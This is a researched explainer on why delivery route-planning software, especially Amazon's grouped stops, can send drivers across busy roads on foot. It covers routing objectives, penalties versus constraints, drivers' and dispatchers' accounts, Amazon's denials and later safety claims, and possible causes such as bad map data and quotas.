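# Why route-planning software sends drivers across busy roads, and what can prevent it

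## How software turns addresses into a route

Route-planning software starts with a list of addresses, a digital map and a fleet of vehicles. It computes which driver serves which address, in what order, from which parking place and along which roads. A driver's phone can then show an instruction to park in one place and deliver to seven houses on both sides of the road. This example comes from a drawing in Vice's *Amazon’s Cost Saving Routing Algorithm Makes Drivers Walk Into Traffic*, an article about Amazon's route-planning software. The drawing illustrates a type of stop and does not record a real one.

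A route can expose a driver to fast traffic in two ways. One is a crossing on foot, where the driver parks and walks across the road to a door on the other side. The other is a turn across traffic, where the vehicle passes through an opposing or crossing stream, as in a left turn where people drive on the right. The software introduces these movements at partly different steps of planning, and a setting that prevents one can cause the other.

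### Navigation, vehicle routing and arc routing

Navigation from one start to one destination, as in a ride-hailing trip, usually means finding the quickest path between them.

Google, which publishes the free routing toolkit OR-Tools, describes the vehicle routing problem as finding the best routes for a fleet that must visit a set of locations, where "best" usually means the least total distance or cost. With a single vehicle, it becomes the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every location. Parcel delivery is a vehicle routing problem because a van stops at only some of the addresses on a street.

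Arc routing concerns whole streets. *Edge Covering*, a textbook section on the subject, explains it through the "Chinese postman's problem", in which a mail carrier wants the shortest route that starts and ends at the post office and covers every street in the area at least once. Street sweeping poses the same problem. The planner has to decide whether one pass serves both sides of a street, with the carrier crossing back and forth (a zigzag delivery), or whether each side needs its own pass. In vehicle routing, that question comes up only if somebody attaches a side of the road to each address. According to Cuvelier, Didier and colleagues in *OR-Tools' Vehicle Routing Solver*, users of that toolkit who want to serve whole streets must first convert each street into a point to visit.

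### From the map to the driver's directions

The software stores the road network as a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node represents an intersection, and each edge represents a stretch of street with a length or travel time. The software converts an address into a position along an edge. Whether the house is to the left or right of that edge is a separate piece of data, and without it, later steps cannot count crossings.

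The software then fills a table with the driving time from every stop to every other. The time from one stop to another can differ from the time back, as Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2022) point out in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* for a large set of routes that Amazon released to researchers. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), which introduced that data set, reports that its times are averages from past journeys. The quickest path between two stops may include a left turn across a busy road. The table keeps only the total number of seconds, which includes the usual wait to turn but doesn't reflect the danger, so a quick, dangerous turn will look good.

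A route to a single address can also require the driver to cross the road on foot. Google tells developers that a route may place a stop on the opposite side of the road from the address unless they switch on the property sideOfRoad. Google's *U-turn avoidance* describes another setting, which makes a vehicle leave a stop facing the way it arrived. This avoids an awkward manoeuvre, but the driver may then have to cross the road to reach the door, so Google advises using the setting where crossing on foot is safe and sideOfRoad where it is not. Verizon Connect's *Specifying Default Routing Behavior*, a help page for fleet managers, describes a stricter rule called "same side routing", under which the vehicle may not cross the centre line to reach a stop. If the address is on the far side of a dead-end street, the van drives to the end and turns round. If it is just before an intersection,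 the van goes round the intersection and comes back. The driver no longer has to cross on foot, but the vehicle drives further and makes extra turns.

Next, the software decides which addresses will share a parking place. Together they form a grouped stop, which Amazon's engineers call "stop consolidation". Amazon Flex's *How to adjust your delivery route for increased flexibility* (2024), a page for the company's freelance drivers, describes it as a suggested stop with several "delivery locations" around it. Grouping is meant to save time. *The Role of Walking in Last Mile Urban Delivery* (2025) draws on more than 1,800 deliveries by a parcel carrier and a beverage carrier in Seattle, and reports that drivers for both walked further in order to park better or to serve several customers from one stop. In its simulations, drivers who were more willing to walk made fewer stops and drove fewer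 miles.

This step introduces repeated crossings on foot, because when the seven houses share one parking place, some are across the road from the van whichever side it parks on. The number of crossings depends largely on how the software forms the groups. *Does Parking Matter?* (Reed, Campbell and Thomas, 2021) describes earlier work that took the groups as given, based either on what drivers in London did or on geographical proximity. Grouping by proximity alone can put two houses that face each other across a highway in the same group.

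Assignment divides the work among drivers. At Amazon, one delivery station assigns thousands of packages to hundreds of vans. This step determines whether one driver gets both sides of a road or two drivers get one side each, but it does not by itself create a crossing.

The software then puts each van's stops in order. This order determines the turns the van makes and the direction from which it approaches each stop, and therefore the kerb where it is likely to park. The order can introduce either kind of crossing, even if the addresses stay the same.

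In the last step, the software produces turn-by-turn directions from one stop to the next. By default, Google's navigation software for iPhone apps finds the quickest route to the next stop and does not guarantee that the driver arrives on the desired side of the road. A van can therefore end up at the opposite kerb from the one planned. The directions also determine which turns the driver makes, including those across traffic.

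Real systems do not always separate these steps. Reed and colleagues propose a model that chooses the groups, parking places, walking order and driving order together. Cook and colleagues take the assignment to vans as given and order each van's stops separately.

### What the software minimises

To prefer one route to another, the software needs a number for each. The objective function is the quantity it tries to make as small or as large as possible. For a delivery route, a minimal version is:

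total time = driving time between stops + service time at stops

Service time is the time planned for parking, walking and handing over parcels. *Urban context and delivery performance* (Schrader, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also includes the search for a parking space, while Reed and colleagues count that search as part of the drive. Service takes up more of a typical day than driving. Across 6,112 routes that Amazon's drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018, Merchán and colleagues report a mean of 148 stops and 238.5 packages per route, with 3.6 hours in transit and 4.5 hours of service.

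A crossing on foot disappears into this second term. Reed and colleagues write the walk from a parking place *i* to a group of customers *c*₁ to *c*ₘ and back as a sum of legs:

walking time = W(*i*, *c*₁) + W(*c*₁, *c*₂) + … + W(*c*ₘ, *i*)

Each W is the walking time in minutes from one point to the next. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are on opposite sides of the road, W(*c*₁, *c*₂) includes the time to cross, and the formula treats the crossing like any other part of the walk. A driver who cannot carry every parcel at once has to return to the van for the rest. This can add more crossings, which the formula also counts only as extra minutes.

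Suppose the seven houses alternate between the two sides of the street, beginning on the van's side, and each crossing takes ten seconds. A driver who serves them in order along the street crosses six times, which adds one minute to the service time. The plan includes the same minute for a quiet cul-de-sac and for a highway with traffic at 55 miles an hour. An estimate based on past deliveries might be higher for the highway, because drivers wait there for a gap in traffic. But the plan would still count that wait only as lost time and would not include the chance that a car hits the driver.

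The data behind such plans can omit road crossings. Schrader and colleagues note that Amazon's public data set does not show where the van parked or what route the driver walked. It also does not distinguish several packages for one address from packages for several addresses at the same stop. An analyst with only those records cannot count the crossings.

Total time is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want and may leave out part of it. A delivery company presumably wants its parcels delivered cheaply and on time, with nobody hurt, and total time measures some of that. The choice of quantity strongly affects the route. *Edge Covering* notes that a mail carrier might prefer to minimise "pound miles", the weight carried multiplied by the distance, which could give a distinctly different route through the same streets. According to Merchán and colleagues,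 most routing problems in the research literature minimise something explicit, such as total route time or vehicle operating cost.

Planners can add other goals in two ways. A constraint is a condition that every accepted route must meet, however much time that adds. A penalty is an amount added to a route's total time or distance for an unwanted feature, and a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh it. An example in Google's *Penalties and Dropping Visits* uses both. One van can carry 50 units, and three customers want 60 in total. The capacity is a constraint, so no plan can serve all three. Skipping a customer adds a penalty of 100, which is more than all the distances between the customers put together, so the software skips only one. With a small penalty, it would skip others too whenever doing so shortened the drive by more than the penalty.

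Large planning systems combine strict rules with penalties. The preprint *Rethinking Last-Mile Routing at Scale* (Vizzolini, 2026) presents a system for up to a million stops. Its routes must respect each vehicle's loading limit and visit every stop, but they may miss delivery windows and exceed the working day to a limited and measurable extent. People decide how much weight a penalty carries. Cook and colleagues set theirs so that one unit of violation counted as much as 1,500 seconds (25 minutes) of driving.

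### Why the answers are approximate, and why a better solver is not enough

The number of possible routes grows very fast with the number of stops. A van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, too many for any computer to try. Some methods can still find the best order for one van without checking them all. Cook and colleagues found provably optimal orders for 1,107 of Amazon's routes, taking an average of 142 seconds each. Planning for a whole fleet is much harder because the software must also decide which van takes which parcel, and finding an exact answer could take years.

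Commercial planning therefore relies on methods that find good routes without proving that they are the best. OR-Tools, as Cuvelier and colleagues describe it, first builds a set of plausible routes by simple rules, such as always taking the next leg that adds least to the total being minimized. It then makes small changes to those routes, examining hundreds of thousands of candidates or more per second and discarding any that break a constraint. When small changes stop improving the routes, another set of rules guides the search past that point. A last stage tries to improve the best route again or to prove that no better one exists.

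Much of route planning is conventional optimisation, using formulas and search rules that programmers wrote. Machine learning, which makes estimates from past data, often supplies the inputs. In *Amazon*, a set of lecture slides from the company, Csizmadia (2024) gives the example of a model that locates each address before the software divides up and optimises the routes. Schrader and colleagues predict another input, service times, from the buildings and roads in the surrounding area, which they divide into hexagons with sides of about 174 metres. Both sides of a road will often fall within one hexagon. The planned service times in Amazon's data come from the company's own model, which the same researchers call a black box.

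The two can overlap. In *Just Passing Through*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun recount that Amazon sought machine learning and other unconventional methods that would outperform traditional optimisation in its 2021 routing competition. Their own entry won the $100,000 top prize using a conventional search that made small changes to routes, with constraints they had extracted from the routes of past drivers.

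A solver, the program that searches for the best route, can only find routes as good as the objective it uses to compare them. If that objective counts travel time but not danger, a perfect solver will always return a dangerous route over a safe one that takes a second longer.

In the Amazon data, drivers' actual tours took an average of 12,250 seconds of travel, 12.9% longer than the optimal tours, which averaged 10,853. Cook and colleagues infer that the drivers' routes reflect considerations beyond travel time. Some of these are Amazon's own planning rules. For example, drivers tended to finish one delivery zone before starting the next, but adding that rule to the optimal tours lengthened them by only 3.5%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Parking, traffic and the drivers' knowledge of the streets may account for some of the rest. The data do not include the reasons for drivers'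 choices, so it is unknown how much of the gap reflects a wish to avoid dangerous roads.

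## Amazon's grouped stops and the reports of drivers crossing highways

The drawing of seven houses accompanied an investigation by Lauren Kaori Gurley that Motherboard, Vice's technology section, published in June 2021. Gurley spoke to Amazon delivery drivers in seven US states (Florida, Illinois, Michigan, South Carolina, Tennessee, Indiana and California) who described running across streets or highways to follow the directions in Amazon's app. She also interviewed two dispatchers and a person with direct knowledge of the routing algorithm, which about 85,000 contracted drivers in North America and Europe relied on at the time. Amazon denied that its drivers frequently ran across fast roads.

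### What drivers and dispatchers described

Mike, a driver in central Florida who used a pseudonym because he feared losing his job, regularly jogged back and forth across three-lane highways to deliver packages. He had also sprinted across commercial streets at rush hour and crossed rural highways at sundown. He considered small two-lane highways the most dangerous. Their speed limit was often 50 to 60 miles an hour, and they had almost no room to pull over, so he left the van halfway off the road and walked across, often at night.

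A driver in Charleston, South Carolina, said his training had promoted grouped stops as a way to make the job easier. Some of these stops had six packages for one side of the street and seven for the other, including a 50-pound bag of pet food. Few people could carry all of that in one trip, and each extra trip to the far side adds two crossings. On main highways, he sometimes parked on the central strip to avoid running across four lanes at dusk. He then had to cross only half the road to reach either side, but he and the van were between two streams of traffic.

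Two of the accounts come from dispatchers, who follow more routes than a single driver does. One, who had tracked drivers by GPS at a depot in upstate New York, said that some groups of stops included houses a quarter of a mile apart, and that delivering to them could take 15 minutes of running along and across the road, sometimes over four lanes. The other, in Indiana, said that drivers there had to park on one side and run across two very busy lanes "every single day".

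Paula Wood, a former Amazon designer, had made a similar complaint two years earlier, when ProPublica interviewed her for a 2019 investigation with BuzzFeed News. She had worked on Rabbit, the app that Amazon's delivery contractors had to use at the time, and said it sent drivers back and forth across busy roads, with repeated U-turns and left turns. Her complaint seems to be at least as much about the van's path as about drivers crossing on foot, so it only partly supports the later reports.

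The interviews are good evidence that Amazon's software produced grouped stops across fast roads. People in different states and different jobs described the same kind of crossing, and the person who knew the algorithm explained why it happened. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common such stops were. Vice quotes five drivers by location and does not say how many it interviewed. Two of the five had quit that spring, as had the New York dispatcher. Former workers can speak more freely, but people with a complaint are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Gurley asked readers for information about accidents, and the article describes no injury at a grouped stop.

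### Why grouping makes routes cheaper

When a grouped stop has addresses on both sides of a road, a driver can avoid crossing on foot by serving one side, making a U-turn, and parking at least once more to serve the other. The person with knowledge of the algorithm told Vice that without stop consolidation "the routes would be too expensive".

The way Amazon paid for deliveries helps to explain that remark. In 2021 it paid each delivery company a fixed rate per route per day, however long the route took. Its payment for each parcel was therefore roughly:

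payment per parcel = payment per route ÷ parcels per route

If a route carries a quarter more parcels for the same payment, the payment per parcel falls by a fifth. The same source said the main goal was for each driver to deliver as many parcels as possible in a shift, so that fewer drivers were needed. Fewer drivers also meant lower costs for workers' compensation, disability and other benefits.

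A driver in Windsor, New York, told Vice that a route listed as 200 stops really had 240. If each additional stop took one minute for parking and setting off again, serving all 240 separately would add 40 minutes to a ten-hour shift. Across 100 such vans, that would be 4,000 minutes, or the work of almost seven more vans.

But the source was talking about grouping in general, and most groups don't involve a fast road. A group can be seven houses on a quiet street or 20 flats in one complex. If only two of the Windsor driver's 40 extra addresses lay across a highway, serving those two separately would add two minutes of parking, plus the time to turn the van round. The remark explains why Amazon groups addresses, but it doesn't show that separating the ones across highways would take too much time.

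Amazon's managers had also debated whether to pay per route. According to ProPublica, the head of the company's transportation group, Girish Lakshman, proposed in 2013 to pay drivers per package and to cap the number of packages on a route, so that drivers would have time for breaks and unexpected delays. He put the cost at four cents a package. Dave Clark, the new head of logistics, rejected the plan. People familiar with the debate said he doubted it would make deliveries safer, thought Amazon could find better ways to encourage safe behaviour, and preferred to pay per route. An Amazon spokeswoman denied any contention between the two men. Paying per package would have removed Amazon's saving from fuller vans, but it might also have rewarded drivers for hurrying.

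Drivers' daily quotas added time pressure. Those who spoke to Vice reported delivering more than 400 packages in a ten-hour shift, which leaves about a minute and a half for each, including driving. They said quotas had risen during the pandemic while shifts stayed the same length. Four hundred packages was probably more than usual, since a driver based in Bellingham, Massachusetts, gives a typical load of 250 to 300 packages at 170 to 190 stops in a profile on Amazon's website. The mean in the company's 2018 research data was lower than that.

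Planned times could also be too short. Will Gordon, who built a route-planning team at Amazon in 2015 and left the following year, told ProPublica that the company underestimated how long routes took in Los Angeles and some other cities because it did not account for rush-hour traffic. He described a "maniacal focus" on shipments per route and said that safety was routinely overlooked. Amazon denied putting speed ahead of safety. A driver who is behind schedule has a reason to run across the road instead of walking to a crosswalk or waiting for a long gap in the traffic.

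### Which drivers could change the route

Two groups of drivers used Amazon's Flex app in 2021, but only one group is called Amazon Flex drivers. The contracted drivers worked for separate companies, which Amazon calls delivery service partners, and drove Amazon-branded vans. They had to follow the app's directions. Amazon Flex drivers were independent contractors who used their own cars. They also had to use the app, but they could reorder their stops by hand.

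Reordering stops lets a driver override the route only in part. It can change which side of the road the car ends up on, but it does not by itself split a group with addresses on both sides. Drivers need a separate control for that, which Amazon Flex now offers.

Contracted drivers could still depart from the plan in small ways. Vice reported that the app allowed them to make a U-turn, park in a centre turn lane or even drive the wrong way down a street. All of these took extra time, and some broke traffic law. Under Amazon's disciplinary policy, drivers could be dismissed for traffic violations or for leaving a van unattended where parking was not allowed. Where a U-turn was legal and there was somewhere to park on the far side, a driver could therefore avoid crossing on foot but would fall behind. On a narrow highway with no shoulder, even that might not be possible.

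### Amazon's denial

Alexandra Miller, a spokesperson for Amazon Logistics, denied that drivers frequently jaywalk across busy intersections and run across high-speed rural highways. She said the routing system "prioritizes same side of the street deliveries, unless the road is safe to cross". She added that Amazon promptly fixes poor data or defects it identifies in its maps.

Miller denied that the crossings were frequent, while most of the drivers said only that they happened, so both accounts can be true. If all 85,000 contracted drivers worked on the same day and one in a hundred had a grouped stop across a fast road, there would be 850 such stops that day. A company could fairly call this infrequent, and a reporter could still find people in seven states who had experienced it. The Indiana dispatcher's account of daily crossings is harder to reconcile with the denial, unless the roads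 around that depot were unusual.

If same-side delivery worked as Miller described, few of the stops that drivers complained about should have existed. Amazon and its drivers may have disagreed about which roads are safe to cross. Miller did not give the speed limit, number of lanes or volume of traffic above which the software treats a road as unsafe. The map data may also have been wrong. If it listed too low a speed limit for a highway, the software could have treated the highway as a quiet street.

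The word "prioritizes" also leaves open whether same-side delivery is a constraint or a penalty. Only a constraint would rule out every group with stops on both sides of an unsafe road. The source with knowledge of the algorithm told Vice that the routing often makes running across a highway unavoidable. That is more consistent with a penalty, or no rule at all, than with a constraint. But this one anonymous person's account conflicts with a company spokesperson's, and neither gave figures.

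Amazon plans the stops, so it could count how many have addresses on both sides of a road and sort them by the road's speed limit and number of lanes. This would show how often its software proposes crossing busy roads. Outside researchers cannot make this count from the data Amazon has released.

In 2019 Amazon told ProPublica that it had added functions to its software to avoid left turns and U-turns, even when this made a route longer. This suggests that the software could already put vehicle safety ahead of speed. If the software avoids U-turns but keeps stops on both sides of a road in one group, the driver has to cross on foot. The drivers' accounts are consistent with this, but it is not known whether it happened on Amazon's routes.

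### What UPS, the Postal Service and FedEx answered

Vice asked three other carriers whether their routes also forced people to run across the street. UPS said that its drivers deliver to the odd-numbered side until the end of the delivery area, then turn around and deliver to the even-numbered side on the way back. UPS called this safer and more efficient.

A UPS driver following this practice could still group stops by parking once for several neighbours on the same side. The seven houses in the drawing would become two grouped stops, one for each side. The claim that this is more efficient is plausible on a busy delivery street, where the driver makes many deliveries on each pass. On a rural highway with one address on each side, the second pass could add a lot of driving for a single parcel. UPS gave no figures for either kind of road.

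The United States Postal Service said that its carriers occasionally cross on foot at crosswalks, or make zigzag deliveries in certain neighbourhoods. They must obey traffic laws and use crosswalks on busy streets. These rules for carriers offer little help on a highway with no crosswalk nearby, unless route designers also avoid grouping stops on both sides of the highway into one walk.

FedEx said that it combines route optimisation with the local knowledge of its couriers and contractors, but it did not answer the question about crossing on foot. FedEx drivers in Michigan and Illinois told Vice that the company had never required them to cross a busy street on foot and that they could rearrange their stops. One of them had previously driven for Amazon, which makes the comparison between the two companies more informative, but a few drivers in two states are too small a sample to show how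 FedEx operates as a whole.

Stopping in the road to make deliveries is dangerous for other carriers' drivers too. FOX 7 Austin's *FedEx driver struck, injured; APD looking for vehicle that fled scene* describes a collision in North Austin one evening in January 2026. A FedEx driver had stopped his truck in the centre lane to make a delivery, and an SUV hit him as he got out. His injuries were not life-threatening. The Charleston driver's habit of parking in the middle of a highway carries the same risk.

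### What Amazon has said since 2025

Amazon's programme has grown since Gurley's investigation. Vice counted more than 800 delivery service partners worldwide in 2021, and Amazon put the number at 4,500 in September 2025. Its public pages now mention road crossings. Amazon Flex's *Optimizing your delivery route* (March 2025) lists among the app's features information that helps drivers arrive on the same side of the street as the delivery "to avoid busy road crossings". Amazon Flex's *How we improve routes to optimise your delivery experience* (April 2026), a page for Australian drivers, explains that the app will suggest parking on the correct side to help minimise crossings "whenever possible".

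Both pages address freelance Flex drivers, and neither says that contracted van drivers get the same features. Both also describe help with where to stop the car, which works well for a single address. But if a grouped stop includes houses on both sides of the road, the driver has to cross whichever side they park on. The Australian page describes combining packages into one stop, which may include "several nearby deliveries", immediately before it describes minimising crossings, but it does not explain what the software does when the two aims conflict.

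Grouped stops therefore remain in use, and Amazon is still developing tools for them. Amazon Flex's *Making multi-location delivery stops easier to navigate* (2026) describes a new screen that appears after the driver parks and sorts all the packages for a stop by delivery location. The screen is meant to save drivers from walking back to the vehicle for a forgotten package. When a stop includes addresses on both sides of a road, it could also save them two extra crossings. The page's examples, however, are apartment complexes and office buildings, where drivers may not have to cross a road between deliveries.

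Amazon's claims about contracted drivers are broader. In September 2025, it said it had developed routing technology that analyses traffic patterns and road conditions "to design safer routes". It also reported that behaviours such as speeding and distracted driving had fallen by 32% over a year. Those behaviours happen while driving, so the figure doesn't show whether the new routes involve fewer crossings on foot.

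Amazon then made a larger announcement on 21 September 2026. Newsroom America's *Amazon Invests Another $1.9 Billion in Delivery Service Partner Program* (2026) reports that Amazon will put a further $1.9 billion into the programme in 2027, partly to raise drivers' pay, and has spent more than $543 million on safety since 2022. By the end of 2026, half of the electric vans Rivian builds for the network are due to have cameras that identify vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on all sides. PYMNTS's *Amazon Invests $1.9 Billion in Delivery Safety and Pay* (2026) adds that the company's optional smart glasses can display walking directions, and that the app will warn of accidents and roadworks. Neither article mentions how many times a route makes a driver cross a road.

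In a message to drivers, Amazon says the $543 million investment has paid for seasonal safety supplies and vehicle improvements, among other things. It does not say how much went to routing.

Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Deepens Focus On Delivery Safety, AI And Driver Experience* describes a new routing feature that accounts for reduced visibility after sunset, which sounds like a response to drivers who reported crossing highways in the dark. According to the message, the software adjusts the time estimates for stops after sunset. A driver with more time has less reason to run, but may still have to cross the same road in the dark.

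Amazon has described its main safety result, a fall in serious crashes, in two ways. In its announcement, it reported that serious crashes fell by more than 23% last year. In its message to drivers, it reported that the rate of serious crashes improved by more than 23% while total miles driven rose by 27%. Both would be improvements, but the first would mean a much larger drop in the number of crashes. If the rate per mile fell by 23% and miles rose by 27%, the number of serious crashes fell by only about 2% (0.77 × 1.27 ≈ 0.98). If the number itself fell by 23%, the rate per mile fell by about 39%.

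Neither version defines a serious crash or makes clear whether it includes a car hitting a driver who is on foot. A count limited to crashes of Amazon's vans would miss such a collision. Local 10's *Amazon driver struck by car while delivering packages in west Miami-Dade* (2026), for example, describes surveillance video from March 2026 in which an Amazon driver steps out of her truck and a passing car hits her and does not stop. WSVN, another Miami station, reported that she was recovering at home. Neither station attributed the collision to the route or to a grouped stop.

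## Why an efficient route can include a dangerous crossing

The crossings that drivers described to Vice in 2021 can happen even if the software works as its designers intended. The argument has three premises:

1. Planning software ranks routes by time or cost.
2. Crossing a road on foot often takes less time than turning the van round and parking again.
3. Danger has little or no weight in the ranking.

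If all three are true, the software will choose the crossing wherever it is quicker.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a four-lane road is 48 feet wide, with a speed limit of 50 miles an hour and three addresses on each side. The driver parks on one side and makes a separate trip for each of the three parcels going to the far side, which means crossing the road six times. Each crossing takes 14 seconds at a walking pace of about 3.4 feet a second.

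The alternative is to serve the near side first, drive on to a place where the van can turn, and come back along the far side. This adds 90 seconds for an extra mile of driving and 60 seconds to park again.

crossing on foot: 6 × 14 = 84 seconds

turning round: 90 + 60 = 150 seconds

If the rest of the work takes the same time either way, software that counts only time will keep the six addresses in one grouped stop and save 66 seconds. This calculation leaves out the wait for a gap in traffic. If that wait averaged more than 11 seconds per crossing, the grouped stop would be slower.

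### How well each premise holds

Ranking routes by time or cost is standard in routing research and in toolkits such as Google's. The evidence that Amazon's software does this is less direct, and comes mainly from the anonymous source who described the software's goals to Vice. A program can leave safety out of the ranking even when its designers have safety in mind. Cook and colleagues describe the aim of van routing as reducing the time and cost of delivery "while keeping drivers safe", but their program judges a tour by its travel time and penalties, and has no term for danger.

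The comparison also depends on which parts of the time the software counts. Schrader and colleagues note that planning tools largely ignore the search for a parking space. If the software in the example left out all 60 seconds of parking, turning round would appear to take 90 seconds, only six more than crossing. Including the parking time would make the plan more accurate but also make the crossing look better.

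Whether crossing is quicker than turning round depends on the road and the load. With the other figures unchanged, turning round is quicker if the detour takes less than 24 seconds, enough time to drive about a quarter of a mile at the same speed. It is also quicker if the driver needs six trips to the far side, because 12 crossings take 168 seconds. A driver who can carry all three parcels at once crosses only twice, which takes 28 seconds, and hardly any detour would be quicker.

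Detours take a long time compared with the drives between stops on a typical city route. Schrader and colleagues studied Amazon routes that stayed within the limits of four American cities. They found that the average drive between stops took 80 seconds, and that half of these drives took 56 seconds or less. The 90-second detour in the example would take longer than the average drive.

But crossing is quick only if the driver walks straight across the road. If the nearest crosswalk is 300 feet away, using it adds 1,200 feet of walking to each round trip, or nearly six minutes at the same pace. If the software included that walk in its calculations, it would route the van to turn around instead, even if it minimized only time.

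The premise that danger has little or no weight is the hardest to check, and Amazon's statement to Vice about same-side delivery contradicts it. Amazon's *Navigating to and from delivery stops with ease* (2026), a page for freelance drivers in Britain, adds that its app's maps mark railway crossings and bike lanes and that these cues "help us build safer delivery routes". If so, some kinds of danger affect Amazon's routes. But these hazards matter mainly while driving, and the page does not mention the speed or width of roads that drivers cross on foot.

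Software can also account for danger but give it too little weight. Suppose it added a ten-second penalty for every crossing of a fast road. In the example, crossing on foot would then count as 144 seconds, still less than the 150 for turning round. The driver would get the same route as before, even though the company could truthfully say that its software takes dangerous crossings into account.

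The argument also assumes that the software compares the two plans, which it may not do. If an early step groups the six addresses because they are close together, and later steps only put the groups in order, the software never evaluates a plan that splits them up. The grouping rule then causes the crossing, which could remain even where turning round would be quicker.

### Four causes that look alike

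Several faults can cause the software to send a driver across a dangerous road, so a driver's report of the crossing does not show which fault caused it. Someone with access to the software and the delivery operation could distinguish four of these faults by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Safety term missing or too small | Enter a higher speed limit and more lanes for the road, but keep all driving and walking times the same | The software still plans the crossing |
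| Wrong map data | Correct the map and plan again | The crossing disappears |
| Learning from unsafe behaviour | Retrain the software on records of drivers who did not run and who parked on the address's side, then plan again | The crossing disappears |
| Quotas that make drivers hurry | Keep the route, but give drivers fewer parcels or more time | Drivers stop running, or start using crosswalks |

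Making the road more dangerous in the data, without changing any travel times, tests whether the software responds to danger at all. A more obvious test for a missing safety term would be to add one and see whether the crossing disappears, but this would not identify the cause, because a large enough penalty will remove a crossing whatever caused it.

Two causes can also occur together and make each other harder to detect. If the map lists a 50-mile-an-hour highway at 25, and the software ignores speed limits when it groups addresses, correcting the map will change nothing. An engineer who stopped investigating at that point might conclude that the map had been right. Correcting the map would also be a fair test of Amazon's statement to Vice. If the software avoids grouping addresses across unsafe roads, it should split the stop once it has the true speed limit.

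#### Missing geography in Nagasaki

Fifteen subcontracted Amazon drivers in the Japanese city of Nagasaki announced in September 2022 that they had unionised, and they blamed the company's algorithms for unworkable routes and deadlines. *Amazon drivers rebel against unrealistic A.I. delivery routes* (Taylor, 2022) quotes Tatsuya Sekiguchi, an official of the union that organised them, who said the system often failed to account for "rivers or train tracks or roads that are too narrow for vehicles". Amazon's representatives were not immediately available for comment.

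Software could mistakenly treat two addresses as neighbours because they are close in a straight line. If a river runs between them, the driver has to go round by a bridge, and the stop takes much longer than planned. The company's figures then show a late delivery, which gives the company a reason to correct the map. If a highway separates the addresses, the figures may not reveal the mistake, because a driver who runs across can finish on time.

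Sekiguchi's example supports the general point that planned routes can ignore physical barriers, but it is not evidence about dangerous crossings, because he did not describe drivers crossing roads on foot. His remark also does not establish that the maps were wrong. The software may have had the river in its data and still grouped addresses by straight-line distance, in which case correcting the map would not help.

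The Nagasaki drivers also complained about their workload, so better maps would have addressed only some of their complaints. One driver told a local news outlet that the number of parcels had risen significantly after Amazon introduced an AI system about a year earlier, and that he worked more than 12 hours a day. The drivers were legally sole proprietors, so Japan's rules on working hours and overtime pay did not apply to them. They asked for a new contract with shorter hours, higher daily pay and money for fuel.

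#### Quotas

A quota can lead a driver to make a dangerous crossing even when the planned route doesn't require one. If the plan treats the two sides of the road as separate stops, a driver who is behind schedule may still park once and walk across to deliver to both. Changing the objective function would not prevent this.

The route plan and the quota are easy to confuse as causes when a planned stop requires a crossing. The plan requires the driver to cross the road, but the quota may be why they run instead of waiting. Giving drivers more time would reduce the running but leave the crossing in the route.

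### Learning from what drivers did

Some planning software learns from past routes instead of relying only on a formula for travel time. Copying experienced drivers may make routes safer, because they know which roads to avoid. It can also preserve their bad habits, unless somebody checks which behaviour the software copies.

In its 2021 Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which drew more than 220 teams, Amazon made similarity to drivers' routes the goal. Amazon's *Winning Last Mile Challenge team addresses problem of combining mathematical routes* describes the task as predicting the routes that experienced drivers chose. When it announced the competition, Amazon said that drivers know things that existing planning models don't capture, including where to park and "which stops can be conveniently served together".

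The organisers scored each entry by comparing its order of stops with the order the driver had followed. Cook and colleagues explain that the score was the product of two measures of the difference, one of which accounted for the travel time between stops. A perfect match scored zero. On their test routes, random orders averaged 0.915 and the quickest possible tours 0.070. Copying the drivers' habit of finishing one delivery zone before starting the next lowered the score to 0.049.

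The score therefore measured how closely an entry imitated the driver's route, regardless of why the driver had chosen it. Reproducing a dangerous shortcut improved an entry's score as much as reproducing a detour that a driver had made to avoid a dangerous road.

Amazon rated 2,718 of the 6,112 training routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low, and asked entrants to match the high-quality ones. According to *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022), planning experts assigned these ratings. Cook and colleagues say Amazon did not disclose the reasons for the ratings. They would have discouraged entrants from copying dangerous routes if the experts marked such routes down, but could have encouraged it if the experts looked only at speed and completed deliveries.

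The winning program used such labels when it chose one past route from the same depot to guide each new route. It counted the zones the two routes shared and multiplied the count by 2 if the past route was high quality, 1.5 if it was medium and 1 if it was low. A low-quality route could still become the guide if it shared more than twice as many zones with the new route as any high-quality route did.

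However, the competition had little to do with crossings on foot, since its data left out the driver's walking route. Even the order of neighbouring stops had little effect on the score. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) reports an average score of 0.0206 when the zones were in the right order but the stops inside each zone were shuffled at random. The same entry's full method, which had to predict the order of the zones, scored worse, at 0.0381. A zone held about seven stops on average, so a program could do well without knowing how drivers moved between nearby houses. The competition also does not show that the software Amazon uses for its deliveries learned to send anyone across a highway.

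The drivers didn't choose their routes entirely on their own either. They started with a tour that Amazon's software had computed and adjusted it as they went. If a driver followed a dangerous instruction because the company required it, the record would show only that an experienced driver had taken that route. Software trained on the record could then repeat its own earlier mistake as if it were an expert's choice.

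#### Parking places and running times

Amazon tells its British freelance drivers that the parking places it suggests are "based on where other delivery drivers have parked". This is a sensible way to find a space, since a vehicle probably fits where many drivers have stopped, but the place may be on the wrong side of the road. If most drivers have parked on the near side of a highway and walked across, the app may recommend the same spot to the next driver. Amazon does not say whether it removes such places from its suggestions.

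Drivers' past behaviour could also distort the planned service time. This is an inference, and no published evidence shows it has happened at Amazon. In the example, a driver who runs at eight feet a second crosses the 48-foot road in six seconds instead of 14. Six crossings then take 36 seconds, so grouping the two sides appears to save 114 seconds instead of 66. If a model learned from enough records like this, it would predict a shorter service time for the next driver, who would have to run to keep up and would add another fast crossing to the data.

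Whether this happens depends on how Amazon's undisclosed model estimates service time. Drivers who wait a long time for a gap in traffic would lengthen the estimate, and the company may discard records that look implausibly fast. Amazon could check by comparing the planned times for stops where drivers ran with those for similar stops where they walked.

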